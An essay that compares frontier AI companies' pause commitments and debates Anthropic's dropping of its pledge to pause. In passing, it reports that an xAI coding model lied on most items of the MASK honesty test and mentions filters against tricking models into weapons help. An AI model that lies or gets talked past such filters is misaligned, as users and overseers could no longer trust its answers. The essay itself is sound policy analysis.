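OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains that a model must now pass a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and again before public release. A model stays at its current stage unless it passes, so nobody has to decide separately to pause. The halt at the Critical level is meant to stop a dangerous model from becoming more capable during the research stage, which the review can't do.

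### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework also has a competitor-contingent clause. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the level of safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

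OpenAI's clause on safeguards could shorten a pause. A company can specify and build weaker safeguards sooner, so a pause that depends on them may end earlier. Outsiders can check some of the conditions, particularly the public acknowledgement. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, the requirement to have stronger ones is easy to meet, and the main protection is then OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk.

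A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any of these conditions applying. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have already released. This is part of the ordinary assessment, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a competitor's model influenced the result.

If competitors are careless, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards but must still do better than they do. In the same situation, Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse altogether. Anthropic would still have its ordinary safeguards and reporting duties, but it would not have to hold a model back until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained.

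### Separate documents for the law

In its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. It commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. The document's top tier for cyberattacks describes the same abilities as the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, but the passage on what OpenAI will do about excessive risk doesn't mention halting development.

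OpenAI names this governance document as its official framework under California's law. The state can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, so the promise not to deploy may be easier to enforce than the stronger promise to halt development. The *Preparedness Framework* may also fall under the law, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. Anthropic likewise uses separate compliance documents where the legal definition of catastrophic risk differs from its own. Readers may therefore have to consult two frameworks and work out which one applies to learn what either company has promised.

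### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, once a model had reached a capability threshold, the company would make it generally available only after an internal governance body had accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. The framework mentioned putting development on hold only as a possibility, so pausing training was at the company's discretion.

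Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the risk. The promised response is definite, but the word "uniquely" considerably narrows the condition that triggers it. The condition depends on marginal risk, so a competitor's release can keep it from being met. OpenAI, by contrast, has to go through a public procedure before it formally lowers its safeguards because of a rival.

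xAI's 2025 framework used the weakest verb of the three. The company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if letting it run would unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. This is a discretionary pause even when xAI itself has concluded that the danger is real. It also applies to a system that is already running, so it doesn't tell xAI to stop training a dangerous model.

| Clause | Condition | Response | How the pause ends |
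|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | Highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Will delay development and deployment as needed | Strong safety argument, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain the risk | Will delay development and deployment as needed | Anthropic matches or exceeds their risk reduction |
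| Anthropic, other cases | None stated | Would strongly consider pausing | None stated |
| OpenAI, High model | Model significantly increases an existing danger | Will not release | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical model | Model creates a new kind of danger | Halt further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 text | Model reaches a capability threshold | No general release; may put development on hold | Governance body accepts a safety case, for release |
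| Meta, 2025 text | Model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop development | Meta can reduce the risk |
| xAI, 2025 text | Running the system would unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe | May temporarily shut the system down | xAI has a more targeted response |

### How the frameworks scored in 2025

Most companies' wording is closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development. The frameworks also did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it.

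The researchers drew their 65 criteria from established risk management practice in fields including aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion as a percentage. Ideally, a company would make if-then commitments in which both the danger and the required protection are measurable, and would commit to pausing development or deployment until it can provide that protection. A clause that merely permits a pause falls short, as does a firm promise with no measurable condition.

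Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, where some methods for measuring risk don't exist yet. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

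Companies scored poorly on two measures that bear directly on pause clauses. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The median score for giving an executive specific responsibility for risk was zero, although Anthropic received 75 per cent. Outsiders therefore could not tell from most companies' frameworks which executive would be responsible for raising the need for a pause.

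The percentages measure whether a company has written down the relevant commitments, not whether it keeps them. A company that often paused without having promised to would still score badly. The scores are also partly subjective, so small differences between companies probably mean little.

Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the company rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared. The new policy drops the pause pledge but adds risk reports and, in some cases, outside review, so its overall score could be higher or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has not changed since the study, so the criticism of vague thresholds and unclear decisions still applies to the text under which OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

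## The case that discretion makes the commitment hollow

Under its 2025 framework, xAI "may" shut down a system it believes is dangerous, and Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its two promises to delay don't cover. Critics think clauses like these commit a company to nothing. Some made this argument before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) wrote that it "does not suffice" for a developer to say it may pause if necessary, and wanted regulators to set the required response before any model became dangerous. Most of the other arguments came from the dispute over Anthropic's decision.

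### A promise to pause if one decides to pause

A company that promises to pause when it decides to pause can break that promise only by deciding to pause and then carrying on, which few people worry about. By contrast, a company that promises to pause when a model passes eight danger tests breaks its promise if it carries on after the eighth. The discretionary clause gives the public nothing it didn't already have, because a developer with no safety framework is just as free to stop.

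Lawyers call a promise illusory when the person making it keeps a free choice about whether to perform. A contract generally requires each side to give or promise something in return, and an illusory promise doesn't count, so usually neither side can enforce the agreement. In Strong v. Sheffield, which New York's highest court decided in 1895, a creditor had a woman guarantee her husband's debt and said he would hold the note until he wanted his money. He waited about two years before demanding payment. The court ruled that she owed him nothing, because he had never promised to wait for any length of time, and his later patience didn't change what he had agreed to. By the same reasoning, if a company stops work for six months under a discretionary clause, its restraint doesn't turn the clause into a promise.

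The best reply also comes from contract law. In Mattei v. Hopper, a 1958 California case, a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing. The court enforced the contract because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith. He could reject leases he honestly thought poor, but he couldn't claim to be dissatisfied just because he had lost interest in the land.

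A company's discretion to pause could have similar limits. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks", which *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes as an example of discretion. If good faith applied, OpenAI's leaders could accept a risk only after looking at the evidence and honestly concluding that the risk was tolerable. Likewise, Anthropic's officers could not claim to have strongly considered a pause they never discussed.

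But somebody has to enforce good faith. The seller in the Californian case had a contract, could go to court, and could have the buyer questioned under oath about why he disliked the leases. A published safety framework usually isn't a contract with anyone, because the public pays nothing for it and promises nothing in return. A customer or shareholder might sue a company for lying about its procedures, but winning wouldn't require the company to pause. California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but if a framework only requires a developer to consider pausing, the developer can consider it, carry on, and still comply.

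So the objection succeeds against a clause that says only that a company "may" pause. It is weaker against Anthropic's clause, because the same policy requires the company to publish its reasons for continuing, and failing to do so would break the policy. But that requirement is procedural, and nothing in the clause limits what Anthropic may decide.

### Why a sincere intention can fail

A company can sincerely write a pause clause and still never use it. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its makers will have good reason to abandon it when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that announces it will not build dams on a flood plain because it wants nobody to build houses there. People build houses anyway because they can foresee that the dams will then be worth their cost and the government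 will build them. The government may have meant what it said, and its later decision to build the dams may be the right one.

A pause clause is open to the same problem. A company gets the benefits of promising a pause, such as goodwill and easier recruitment, when it publishes the clause and the pause is still hypothetical. By the time a dangerous model appears, the company has already had those benefits and paid for the training, and its rivals may be weeks behind. *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter essay about Anthropic's revision, adds that investors want returns, governments want an advantage over other countries, and researchers want to work on the next system. It argues that a principle nobody has the authority to enforce "has to win the argument again every time pressure returns". Under a discretionary clause, the company decides whether to pause when its reasons for continuing are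 strongest.

Precommitment is the standard remedy for temptation. Odysseus could safely listen to the Sirens because he was tied to the mast and the crew steering the ship had wax in their ears. Under a discretionary pause clause, the executives who feel the pressure to continue also decide whether to pause.

Critics also point to AI companies' record on safety promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that AI companies always abandon promises of expensive safety measures when the time comes to pay for them. Yudkowsky could recall one exception, when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with the promise of an ethics board. Mowshowitz puts more hope in a company that makes a sacrifice to take a stand today than in one that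 promises to take a stand later. He credits Anthropic with taking such a stand in its confrontation with the US Department of War.

Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's 2023 policy, predicted a substantial chance that its commitments would at some point force the company to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market put the chance at about zero, but Anthropic had by then removed the commitments that could have forced a pause, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

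A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that people who say "I told you so" should link to their original warning. The commenter cited Mowshowitz, who had bet on "no" in that market, as someone with better evidence. The commenter also accepted that companies feel strong pressure to race but denied that this makes a policy empty. A promise can change some decisions even if the company breaks it in the hardest case.

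A company may also drop a promise because it has learned the promise was a bad one. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company had come to feel that stopping training while competitors raced ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone." Habryka, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or given in to pressure, since it will offer much the same explanation in both cases.

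The critics' main example also doesn't show that discretionary clauses are worse than firm ones, because the promise Anthropic abandoned was firm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats the problem as common to voluntary commitments generally. It compares several AI governance systems on six dimensions and rates the AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing on four. One reason is that when one company weakens its standards, the others have an incentive to follow.

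### Why outsiders can't show a breach

Suppose Anthropic releases a model that most outside researchers consider too dangerous. Its officers say they strongly considered a pause and decided against it. Nobody outside the company can disprove this, and pausing would also have complied with the clause. Critics conclude that the clause can't earn trust because the company can't violate it.

Outsiders also lack evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external checks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised outside audits exist. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. No company scored above 50 per cent for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall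 short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less.

Critics can check a company's conduct against a numerical rule. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI set a rule that it could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can judge that excuse for themselves because they know both the limit and the score. Critics could not make a similar complaint under xAI's statement that it "may" shut down a dangerous system.

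Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports in Anthropic's new policy, but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly without any single moment that set off alarms. Critics would then be unable to point to a particular day when the company should have stopped.

Mowshowitz thinks this removes the only penalty for breaking the old promises, which was that people would be angry at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy at Anthropic, had complained that people treated the old one as a set of hard commitments. Mowshowitz answered that their anger was the enforcement mechanism. He doubts that falling short of an aspiration will ever embarrass a company as much as breaking a promise.

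Anthropic staff reply that the new policy gives outsiders more to check. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said its commitments still have "some heft" because they include more verifiable transparency about risks, with third parties involved. His colleague Drake Thomas invited critics to attack the methods in the risk reports and the vagueness of the company's safety plans. This is a fair answer about procedure. A missing report is a visible breach and a poor one can damage the company's reputation, but neither would show that Anthropic should have paused.

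A company can also earn trust through its conduct, even if nothing it does could violate its clause. Mowshowitz accepts this, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. (Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.) A voluntary pause may be better evidence of a company's priorities than a required one. A failure to pause is much weaker evidence, because outsiders seldom know whether the danger was great enough to justify pausing.

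### People who relied on the stronger promise

The most personal complaints came from people who had believed the old policy was binding. In the LessWrong discussion of version 3, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He had been pressing them about what he saw as Anthropic's earlier broken promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some also told him that Anthropic aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

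Ruben Bloom described the same sequence. In 2022, Anthropic employees justified their jobs to him by saying that the company would not push the frontier. He wrote that after Anthropic abandoned that position, the scaling policy became the reason to trust the company, and then the policy gave way too.

Habryka's conversations were private, but he could also point to a public exchange. When someone complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. His distinction is logically sound, but Mowshowitz thought a plain reading of the original comments supported Habryka.

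Official wording encouraged the stronger reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" in May 2025, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also summarise the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Yet Thomas said many Anthropic staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3 from January 2025. Although Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release, for more than a year people inside the company had a better idea than outsiders of how long the pledge might last.

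Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked Thomas who had benefited from the firmer impression. He suggested that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas disagreed about regulation, because he thought the policy had been meant to make it more likely by showing that such rules could work. But he agreed that it had played some role in recruitment. He said that Anthropic's early text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than version 3 reflects. He thought this showed poor judgement, and said he was among those who had acted poorly. His account is probably the strongest evidence for the critics, since he works at Anthropic and thinks the new policy is an improvement.

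Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast. In the later discussion, he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises. His point about the warning is only partly persuasive, because the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, a much narrower exception than one for competitors not adopting similar commitments.

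*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an earlier LessWrong post, warned that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and called Anthropic's presentation of it misleading. A company could cite the post as proof that careful readers understood this, but it also supports the complaint that less careful readers didn't.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's promises. He writes that the company now has "no commitments, only statements of intent", so outsiders have to decide whether they trust its leaders to choose well. He asks Anthropic's staff to say they are "intending" to do something instead of saying they are committed to it.

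He also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than breaking the old policy silently or rewriting it just before a release. He suspects that Anthropic was already deciding case by case whether its arguments for releasing a model were good enough. If so, the new text describes its practice more accurately. He stresses that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. He thinks a company may be right to break a promise but should still face consequences for breaking it.

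One of his readers objected that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. If companies learn that only those that make firm promises get blamed, they will have good reason to write "may" from the start.

### When the company can rewrite "must"

Most of these arguments also apply to a firm clause that its author can change. A promise that a company can cancel at any moment without notice is as illusory as one it may simply choose not to perform, but requiring notice makes a difference. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000), an employer had promised to keep a job-security policy unless its business circumstances changed materially. California's highest court held that the employer could end the policy without such a change, but only after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without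 taking away benefits that employees had already earned. By analogy, a "must" clause that takes 90 days to amend binds a company for at least 90 days.

Time inconsistency affects both firm and discretionary clauses, but a company has to do more to escape a firm one. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and Anthropic took a year to adopt it. Replacing the old wording took the company some time and effort and drew a good deal of criticism. A decision not to pause under a discretionary clause might never attract that criticism.

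A breach of a firm clause is easier to prove than a breach of a discretionary one, provided that readers notice when the clause changes. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus without meeting its original requirements. Anthropic's version history didn't explicitly mention the change to this promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss it.

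Zhu found that this kind of omission is common. Across eight revisions that companies had publicly explained, readers could not have identified 64 per cent of the material changes from the explanation alone. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a vague reference to the type of change counts as disclosure. On the stricter measure, companies left out 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. When Anthropic moved to version 3, it explained at length why it was dropping its unilateral commitments but did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

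The complaint about reliance, by contrast, applies mainly to firm clauses. People changed their plans because Anthropic's employees told them the company had bound itself in advance, and they would have had less reason to do so if the policy had said only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing".

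## The case that discretion is honest and necessary

Anthropic's pause pledge led some people to trust the company, and several of them felt betrayed when it dropped the pledge. Defenders of the new policy think Anthropic should never have given the impression that it would stop on its own, because stopping on its own would often be the wrong decision.

Their case appears in Anthropic's announcement of version 3 in February 2026, in Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and in an analysis that Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI. They disagree in places, including on why Anthropic revised the policy. Anthropic cites the political climate as one of its main reasons, since governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky doesn't consider that shift new and says the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws.

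### Promises a company would not keep

Williams and Freund describe three options for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge but use the policy's exception for careless competitors. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third option, although their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative.

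The exception had grown since 2023, when it covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version onwards, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on such an exception has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

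Anthropic says it could also have written safeguard requirements that were easy to meet, because it had left the safeguards for its highest safety levels largely undefined. It decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Critics would have found such a change harder to spot than an announced retreat.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic loses little by being honest, since he doesn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy. He also wanted to make the change early. If Anthropic had waited until a pause was due, he argues, other developers might have learned that they could scrap a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

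This is a good argument for describing one's intentions accurately, but it doesn't show that the intentions are right. A company that openly said it would release any profitable model, however dangerous, would be just as honest. Williams and Freund's preference also depends partly on accepting that a real pause would have done more harm than good. And a company that can't honestly promise to stop for years might still promise to stop for six weeks. Williams and Freund themselves suggest smaller binding promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for Anthropic's safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level.

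If one company can't keep risks low alone, governments presumably have to step in. Karnofsky accepts that regulators may read version 3 as proof that companies' safety recommendations are empty talk, or as proof that governments can't leave safety up to the companies. He thinks both readings are mostly true. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation in March 2026. Amodei has since published an outline of the legislation he wants.

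### Rules written too early

Karnofsky argues that rigid rules make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later only if their writers foresaw the situation correctly. Otherwise, the rules make it harder to do the right thing. He wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks burdensome rules with small benefits turn people against safety work in general.

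Some of Anthropic's early rules had side effects. In 2023 the company promised to test its models every three months. Anthropic later found that this schedule led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, so in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months.

The security rules caused a larger problem. To meet the standard for the third safety level, Anthropic's staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull fixes that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available. If it wasn't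 required, he believes Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the new limits.

The old policy also did some good. Anthropic built filters that make it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made them as robust without the policy or something very like it. Several departments had to cooperate, because the filters affected production systems, customers with legitimate reasons for an exemption, and partners who serve the models on other platforms.

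He thinks this succeeded mostly because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. If he is right, a company can get much of the benefit without threatening to pause. Anthropic relies on this idea in Version 3's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and will grade itself on. A team that misses a goal can expect embarrassment, annoyed leaders and a worse performance review. But Anthropic built the filters while its policy made them a condition of releasing certain models, so the episode can't show that embarrassment alone would have been enough.

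Karnofsky worried most about the higher safety levels, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time except a pause, possibly of several years, or security so strict that it would slow the company almost as much. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements didn't apply soon.

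Anthropic supports this by citing a report from the research institute RAND, which described RAND's top security standard as "currently not possible". The quotation slightly overstates the difficulty, because the industry recommendations in version 3 mostly call for security close to the next level down.

A critic could answer that a company that can't protect a dangerous model should pause. Pausing would be pointless only if it didn't make the world safer. Karnofsky thinks it wouldn't, because other developers would carry on.

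### Reports in place of a pass mark

A company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

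Risk reports set no threshold that a model must pass, so Anthropic can describe a high risk without triggering a pause. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are nearly as dangerous. The reports discuss whether Anthropic's safeguards meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, and cover some models that only its own staff use. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

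Reports are particularly useful when the evidence is unclear, as it has been for biological weapons. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. In a report, the company can set out this evidence and say how confident it is, whereas with a pass mark it eventually has to choose one of two answers.

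The old policy worked fairly well in this case. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly enough that the risk was low. It could be cautious because the safeguards were a reasonable burden and no pause was necessary. Caution would be much more burdensome at a threshold where the only response was to pause.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But evidence too weak to settle the question inside Anthropic is unlikely to persuade anyone outside it. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which the company can't show that its models are safe and can't convince others that they are dangerous.

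Risk reports don't remove all the pressure on Anthropic to play down a danger, because admitting to a grave risk could still lose it customers or attract regulators. Anthropic also decides what to redact, and Williams and Freund say that in most cases it will be judging its own work. They doubt that a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the release anyway would cause as much outcry as breaking a pledge to pause. The public may therefore get more accurate information but have less influence on what the company does. An outside panel could also relieve some of the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because the people who would lose from a pause would no longer decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

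### When a lone pause raises the total risk

The case for dropping the pledge depends heavily on the claim that a careful company may make the world more dangerous by pausing alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents this as a collective action problem, in which the result depends on all developers and no single one can secure it. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

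Other executives have made Kaplan's argument too. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow development alone without help from regulators.

Suppose one company pauses alone. Let R be the risk that the pause removes, A the risk that rivals add because of it, and S the risk that the company would have prevented through safety work it can no longer do. The pause raises total risk only if A + S is greater than R.

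Suppose a careful company adds 2 units of risk and its only rival adds 6, for a total of 8.

| What happens | Careful company | Rival | Lost safety work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Pause, and the rival speeds up a little | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Pause, and the rival speeds up a lot | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pause, but an older model stays on sale and some safety work stops | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 8.5 |

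If the pause removes all of the careful company's risk and no safety work stops, it does harm only if the rival's risk rises by more than a third, to above 8. That threshold can easily fall. In the last row, the rival's risk again rises only to 7, but the pause adds 2 units of risk and removes only 1.5.

The example also assumes that the careful company is still careful. A company would normally consider a pause because it can't make its new model safe enough, so its own share of the risk may have grown. If the careful company adds 5 units of risk, a complete pause backfires only if the rival's risk rises from 6 units to more than 11. A company that drops its safeguards to keep up with a careless rival also weakens its case for staying in the lead.

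R depends on what the company does during the pause. Restarting with the same safeguards only postpones the danger, but if the company uses the time to halve the risk from its future models, the benefit lasts long after the pause ends. A fair comparison therefore covers the years after the pause as well as the pause.

A lone pause could speed up rivals considerably, because customers, investors and researchers may move to companies still building. Karnofsky expects such a pause to galvanise other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. But a rival already training on every chip it can get can't go much faster because a competitor has stopped.

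A could even be negative, in which case rivals would become less dangerous. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, so if the leader stops, the others may feel less pressure to move fast. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky thought in February that, in the current political climate, a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded. He also argued that an offer to stop racing is most believable when it comes from the leader, so a company that falls behind may have less influence over whether everyone slows down.

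S is probably small for a short pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Anthropic's safety researchers would therefore have plenty to study without a new model. The loss would grow in a long pause if other companies' models changed so much that findings from Anthropic's old models no longer applied to them, or if Anthropic could no longer afford the research.

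### What is known about the size of the effect

Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real. Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, though he too expects rivals to keep going if one company pauses alone. None of them estimates how much risk those rivals would add. The most useful figures come from Amodei, whom StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

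These figures give a rough idea of how long a company could pause before losing its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week pause uses up nearly half the lead. If it is one month ahead, the same pause puts it behind. If a Chinese developer is six months behind, the pause uses up less than a quarter of that lead. A pause lasting years, which Karnofsky thought the highest safety levels might require, would erase the lead in all three cases.

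However, losing the lead does not necessarily raise the total risk. The new leader might be nearly as careful, or might already have been moving as fast as it could. The gaps between companies show when their order might change, but not how much more dangerous the world would become if it did. They support the argument against promising to stop for years much better than the argument against promising to stop for weeks.

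Anthropic's own conduct supports this distinction. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, which is a kind of unilateral pause. Anthropic evidently thought the delay worthwhile, even though Amodei called it very substantial in such a close race. It is too soon to tell whether rivals will respond by speeding up.

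Rivals have at least spoken favourably about slowing down. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Such statements are easy to make, and Musk's remark tends to support Anthropic's worry. Still, they suggest that Karnofsky's picture of a company that would look deluded for raising the alarm may already be out of date.

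Karnofsky thinks a company could be right to pause alone in various future circumstances, but he has very low confidence that he could write those circumstances down as a rule, since they depend on the political situation and on which evidence other people would find convincing. This seems to be the best reason for discretion. If A, S and R depend on the circumstances at the time, a company can't work out years in advance whether it should pause.

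The company deciding whether to pause would also be estimating the effects of a pause, at a time when it has an incentive to exaggerate how much its rivals would speed up. Nobody can check what would have happened if it had paused. Karnofsky has a private document on when pausing alone would be right. Publishing it would help outsiders compare Anthropic's later reasoning with what one of the main designers of its policy had thought beforehand.

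### Promises that depend on competitors

A competitor-contingent promise, in which a company says it will hold back if its rivals do too, is an attempt to get the benefit of a pause without the risk of being the only one to stop. The company loses less of its position by pausing when its rivals are careful, and it is free to continue when they aren't. Anthropic's two promises to delay follow this reasoning, since they apply only when it is well ahead or when all its relevant competitors can show that their own models are safe.

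Such promises help most when every company would prefer joint caution to a race but fears being the only cautious one. Karnofsky doubts that the AI industry is like this. He says it doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating but each gains by cheating. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so he presumably means that these companies wouldn't want a joint pause either. If so, no conditional offer would change their minds. His view also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's statement in its policy that a collective action problem drove the revision.

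Even willing companies need a way to check on each other. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its promises hold. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how good rivals' safeguards are, and hard even to know what rivals' models can do while those models are still in training or used only by staff.

Suppose two companies have built good safeguards, and each would gladly wait if it could be sure of the other. Both keep their security measures secret so that thieves can't study them. As a result, neither has strong evidence about the other, so neither promise to pause takes effect and both go ahead.

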